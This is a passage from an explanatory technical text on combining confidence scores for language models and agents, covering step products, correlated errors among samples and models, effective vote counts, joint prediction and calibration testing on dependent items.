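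The average of the ten confidences, 0.95, estimates the share of claims that are true, not the chance that all of them are. The *Luq* score of Zhang and colleagues is an average of this type, which splits each sampled answer into sentences and estimates how strongly the other samples support each one. On biographies written by three open models, its correlation with the share of true claims was between −0.72 and −0.78, compared with −0.17 to −0.29 for an uncertainty score based on the probability of the whole string. An average has an advantage in this test because the share of true claims is itself an average over claims.

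### Steps in a sequence

An agent's confidence at each step also needs a summary. The table compares three summaries for three invented runs.

| Confidence at each step | Product | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.950 | 0.95 |
| 9 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.951 | 0.60 |
| 40 steps at 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.970 | 0.97 |

Each summary ranks the runs in a different order. The average ignores length, so it favours the run with forty steps, any of which could fail. If one wrong step ruins the task, the probability of success can be no higher than the lowest step confidence, which is the upper Fréchet bound. Summing the steps' negative log probabilities ranks the runs in the same order as multiplying their probabilities. Oh and colleagues point out that such a sum is never smaller than its largest term, which is never smaller than a weighted average of the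 terms. The worst step and the average can therefore understate the total but never overstate it.

By the product rule, multiplying the confidences for each step gives the exact probability that all the steps are right, even if they depend on one another, as long as each confidence assumes that all earlier steps were right. The product can be wrong if the confidences also include runs in which an earlier step was wrong. Suppose the first of two steps is right 90% of the time, and the second is right 90% of the time after a correct first step but only 10% of the time after a mistake. The second step is then right 82% of the time overall. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.82 gives 0.74, but both steps are right 81% of the time.

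The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this problem from overconfidence in individual steps, which has the opposite effect. If the system reported 0.98 for each of the forty steps when 0.97 was correct, the product would rise from 0.30 to 0.45. The two errors can cancel out at one task length but not at longer ones, so a product that looks calibrated on short tasks may be miscalibrated on long ones.

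The product of the step confidences also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. An agent that notices a failed payment and tries again may succeed, which is a reason to give later steps more weight. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares ways to summarise uncertainty across steps, such as the average, the last step's value and an average weighted towards the end, and concludes that uncertainty early in a long task can't predict failure.

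Which step's uncertainty score is best to use may depend on the source of the doubt. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent rate its confidence in its action separately from its uncertainty about the user's request. To summarize each rating with a single step, the paper uses the last step for the action and the first step for the request. That makes sense because an ambiguous request is ambiguous from the start, while the agent's final confidence rating can reflect everything that has happened.

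Oh and colleagues tested scores averaged over a run on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers with shop orders or phone problems. They ran each of the 114 tasks in each domain once, with GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. The table shows how well each average separated successes from failures.

| Agent and domain | Success rate | AUROC, log-likelihood | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, stated confidence |
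|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Most of these values are close to 0.5, the expected AUROC of a random score. With 114 tasks, half of them failures, the standard error of a random score's AUROC is about 0.05. Only the three scores for GPT-4.1 on telecom had a statistically significant correlation with success. Kimi-K2.5 failed only four telecom tasks, so its values there provide very little evidence.

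Because Oh and colleagues averaged every score, their test doesn't show whether a sum or the worst step would predict failure better. They suggest instead that the results were poor because averages ignore what each action does. An agent that asks the customer a question can reduce its uncertainty, while one that reasons alone may only become more confident. They propose subtracting the information gained from such questions and sketch how to do it.

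Their concern also applies to the entropy of the whole run, which by the chain rule includes the uncertainty of the customer's replies. A reply that was hard to predict adds to this entropy even if it makes success more likely by telling the agent exactly what it needs. The entropy of the whole run is therefore a poor substitute for the probability of success. Testing the steps separately is also difficult, because only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed mark every turn as right or wrong.

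### Repeated samples from one model

Drawing more samples reduces chance variation, but it doesn't remove an error that all the samples share. Suppose each of k samples is right with probability p, so that its score of 1 or 0 has variance v = p(1 − p), and any two scores have correlation ρ. The share of samples that are right then has variance

v·(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k = vρ + v(1 − ρ)/k.

The last term is sampling noise, which shrinks as k grows. The term vρ comes from shared error and stays the same however many samples the system draws. If the samples were independent, n of them would give a variance of v/n. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of independent votes,

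k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For 16 votes with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent votes is 16/(1 + 15 × 0.3), or about 2.9. Another 16 votes would raise it to only 3.1, and no number of votes could raise it above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, measured this correlation on grade-school mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-7B it was about 0.59, which made 32 samples equivalent to only 1.7 independent votes. Single samples were right 79% of the time, and more than half of the 32 samples were right on only 82% of problems. If the samples had been independent with the same success rate, more than half would have been right on practically every problem.

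Dependence had the opposite effect for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, whose single samples were right 43% of the time. Independent samples would have produced a correct majority on only 21% of problems, but the model's actual samples produced one on 42%.

Yu and colleagues explain both results with a model in which each problem has its own success rate. The fitted rates for Qwen are mostly close to 0 or 1. Samples for any one problem are independent draws, and the correlation appears only across problems, because some are much harder for the language model than others.

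The effective number therefore matters to someone using the samples as evidence about the truth, but not to someone estimating the answer distribution from them.

The formula for how many independent votes a set of samples is worth uses only whether each sample is right, so it can't show whether agreement is a good confidence score. A model might answer 80% of questions correctly every time and the other 20% incorrectly every time. The correlation between its samples' correctness is then 1, and any number of samples is worth one vote. If the model repeats the same wrong answer on each hard question, its samples agree on every question, and agreement can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. If its wrong answers are all different, the samples agree only when they are right, and agreement separates right from wrong perfectly. The formula gives the same result in both cases.

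Some other conditions apply. If the correlations differ between pairs, their average can replace ρ, but the variances must be equal, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. For a majority vote, the formula is only an approximation, since accuracy depends on more than the variance. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates the chance of a correct majority as

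Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/k_eff)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the figures from Yu and colleagues, this gives about 82% for Qwen and 42% for Mistral, which match the observed results.

The correlation must also be measured between errors, not verdicts. If a model repeatedly judges whether other systems' responses are acceptable and never makes a mistake, its verdicts are perfectly correlated across all the responses because they vary with the truth, even though it makes no errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this problem by computing the correlation separately for right and wrong responses. In its test, the two models that reason by default seemed to repeat themselves much more than the others, but the difference disappeared once the correlation was computed separately.

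Varying the prompt reduces the dependence between samples a little. Yu and colleagues compared eight samples from one prompt with one sample from each of eight differently structured prompts. The different prompts lowered the correlation in 55 of 60 combinations of model and task, by 16% on average, which added about 0.3 effective votes. Accuracy changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others. They also used four trial samples per question to estimate the correlation and choose how many samples to draw. This method drew 4 to 10 samples and kept at least 96% of the accuracy of drawing 32. It saves computation but doesn't remove the errors that samples share.

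### Votes from different models

Models from different developers can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)).

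The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when given the correct answers.

All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 items, and that verdict was right 90.9% of the time. If the models' errors were independent, it would have been right 99.99% of the time. A system that calculated its confidence by multiplying the nine models' chances of error would therefore report near certainty for 29 wrong answers.

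"Wrong" here means different from the majority of annotators. Kohli chose a third of the items from those the annotators disagreed on most, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Grouping the items by annotator disagreement explained only 7% of the gap, or 14% with finer groups. But annotator disagreement can't identify every item that is hard for language models in particular.

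Models also share mistakes in other tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper takes to mean that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. A vote can also do worse than the best model simply because most voters are weaker.

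*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to nearly all the questions that both got wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, did so 99.9% of the time, although no public information connects the two models. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. Replacing weak models with strong ones may therefore make each vote more accurate but the votes less independent.

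Correlation between errors is harder to interpret in forecasting, because an error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and everyone forecasting the same event shares that outcome. If three perfect forecasters each gave a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors would always be identical, although none of them had made a mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper also cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, whose errors are also measured against shared outcomes. Shared beliefs therefore probably explain part of the models' correlation, but the human figures come from a different study with different questions.

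### Combining two models' confidences

Suppose two models give the same answer, each with a confidence of 0.8. If their errors are independent and only two answers are possible, the models are both right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04. Since they agree, their answer is right with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. The same calculation in log-odds, log(c/(1 − c)) for a confidence c, adds the two models' values, or subtracts the smaller from the larger if the models disagree.

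In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) correct for dependence by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount w, which they fit on separate validation data. With w = 0.65, the median value they found, the confidence in the example falls from 0.94 to 0.86.

They tested this on 30 pairs of open models, with questions about science, reading, hate speech and the stance of short texts. Each model gave an answer, read the other's reasoning and answered again. It kept its first answer unless its confidence had risen by more than a fitted threshold. The table gives averages over five datasets. The first row uses the confidence after the exchange of one model, which was chosen for its performance on the validation data.

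| Reported confidence | ECE, from token probabilities | Brier score, from token probabilities | ECE, from stated confidence | Brier score, from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model after the exchange | 0.029 | 0.221 | 0.034 | 0.214 |
| Combined as if independent | 0.100 | 0.215 | 0.112 | 0.213 |
| Combined with discount | 0.055 | 0.206 | 0.063 | 0.202 |

The discount roughly halved the calibration error and barely changed how the answers ranked, but a single model's confidence was still better calibrated. The combined confidence had a better Brier score, which also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. Part of that gain may come from the answers themselves, because the ordinary exchange lowered performance on four of the five datasets.

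The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, which Elahi and colleagues attribute to dependence between the models. In a simple case where the log-odds are normally distributed, the right discount for two equally reliable models is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between them. A discount of 0.65 would mean a correlation of 0.54, and the two models would provide as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones.

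Other causes could push the discount below 1. Elahi and colleagues note that the discount is mathematically equivalent to temperature scaling, a standard correction for any kind of overconfidence. Their procedure first calibrates each confidence and then keeps second answers whose confidence rose sharply, which tends to select cases where the confidence is too high by chance. The discount is a useful correction, but its size doesn't measure the dependence between the models. An operator who changes the models or the task would have to refit it.

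### Why good separate predictions are not enough

The examples so far combine separate confidences. A system could instead predict several outcomes jointly, by giving a probability to every combination of them. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that a system can predict each outcome separately as well as possible and still choose badly when a decision depends on several outcomes.

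In their example, a service recommends two films to a new user and succeeds if the user enjoys at least one. The user is equally likely to be either of two types.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type enjoys it | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Second type enjoys it | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the highest separate probabilities. As a pair, they succeed with probability 1 − 0.27 × 0.50, or 0.865, for either type of user. Films 1 and 2 succeed as a pair almost every time, because each type enjoys one of them. A service that used only the averages and assumed independence would calculate a success probability of 0.75 for films 1 and 2 and 0.86 for films 3 and 4, so it would pick the wrong pair.

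Tests of separate predictions can't detect this failure. Wen and colleagues compare two forecasters who both give a coin a two-thirds chance of heads on each toss. One treats the tosses as independent, and the other believes that the coin always lands the same way. If the second is right, both have an expected log score of 0.92 bits on any single toss. On ten tosses predicted jointly, the first forecaster's expected score is 9.2 bits and the second's is still 0.92.

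They also prove that good joint predictions are sufficient for good decisions. Let d be the amount, in natural logarithms, by which a system's expected joint log score exceeds that of the ideal prediction. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the system chooses the best action according to its own joint prediction, it loses at most √(2d) in expected reward. For d = 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. Once d reaches 0.5, the bound no longer guarantees anything, because it is at least 1 and the loss can never be more than 1.

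*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) shows that predictions with the lowest possible log loss when scored one at a time can still lead to decisions no better than random guesses. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) compared several training methods on simulated data. Methods that were about equally good at single predictions differed clearly when predicting ten outcomes jointly, and the methods that were better at joint prediction also led to better decisions. These experiments used small networks, so they don't show how large the problem is for language models.

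A language model makes the equivalent of a joint prediction when it reports its confidence in a combination of claims, such as "all ten claims in this biography are true". Developers can test this confidence with the Brier score, as with any other yes-or-no claim. Training a model only on the accuracy of each claim does not reward it for learning whether its errors tend to occur together.

### Calibration tests on dependent items

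Dependence also affects the tests. In the previous section's example, a system reported 0.9 confidence in each of 100 answers, of which 80 were right. If the answers are independent and the reports are correct, the share of right answers has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 0.03. The gap of 0.10 is more than three standard errors, which is strong evidence of overconfidence.

Now suppose the 100 answers are ten claims from each of ten biographies, and errors within a biography have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for effective votes applies here too, with ten claims per biography in place of k. Each biography is worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent answers, so the whole test is worth about 18. The standard error rises to 0.07, and the gap is only 1.4 standard errors. A calibrated system could easily produce a gap that size by confusing two of the ten people with somebody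 else.

The gap is the same in both cases, but a tester who assumes independence will be far too sure of it. The same mistake makes one system look reliably better calibrated than another when the difference comes from a few documents. It also leads the tester to underestimate the ECE that chance alone would produce. With these figures, a perfectly calibrated group would show an average gap of about 0.06, rather than the 0.02 expected under independence.

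Many tests contain related items, such as several wordings of one fact, several questions about one passage or repeated samples for one question. Adding related items increases the number of answers much faster than the amount of evidence. When testers estimate the error, they can allow for this by resampling whole groups, such as all the claims from one biography, instead of single answers. They should also report the number of groups, because even this method is unreliable with as few as ten.
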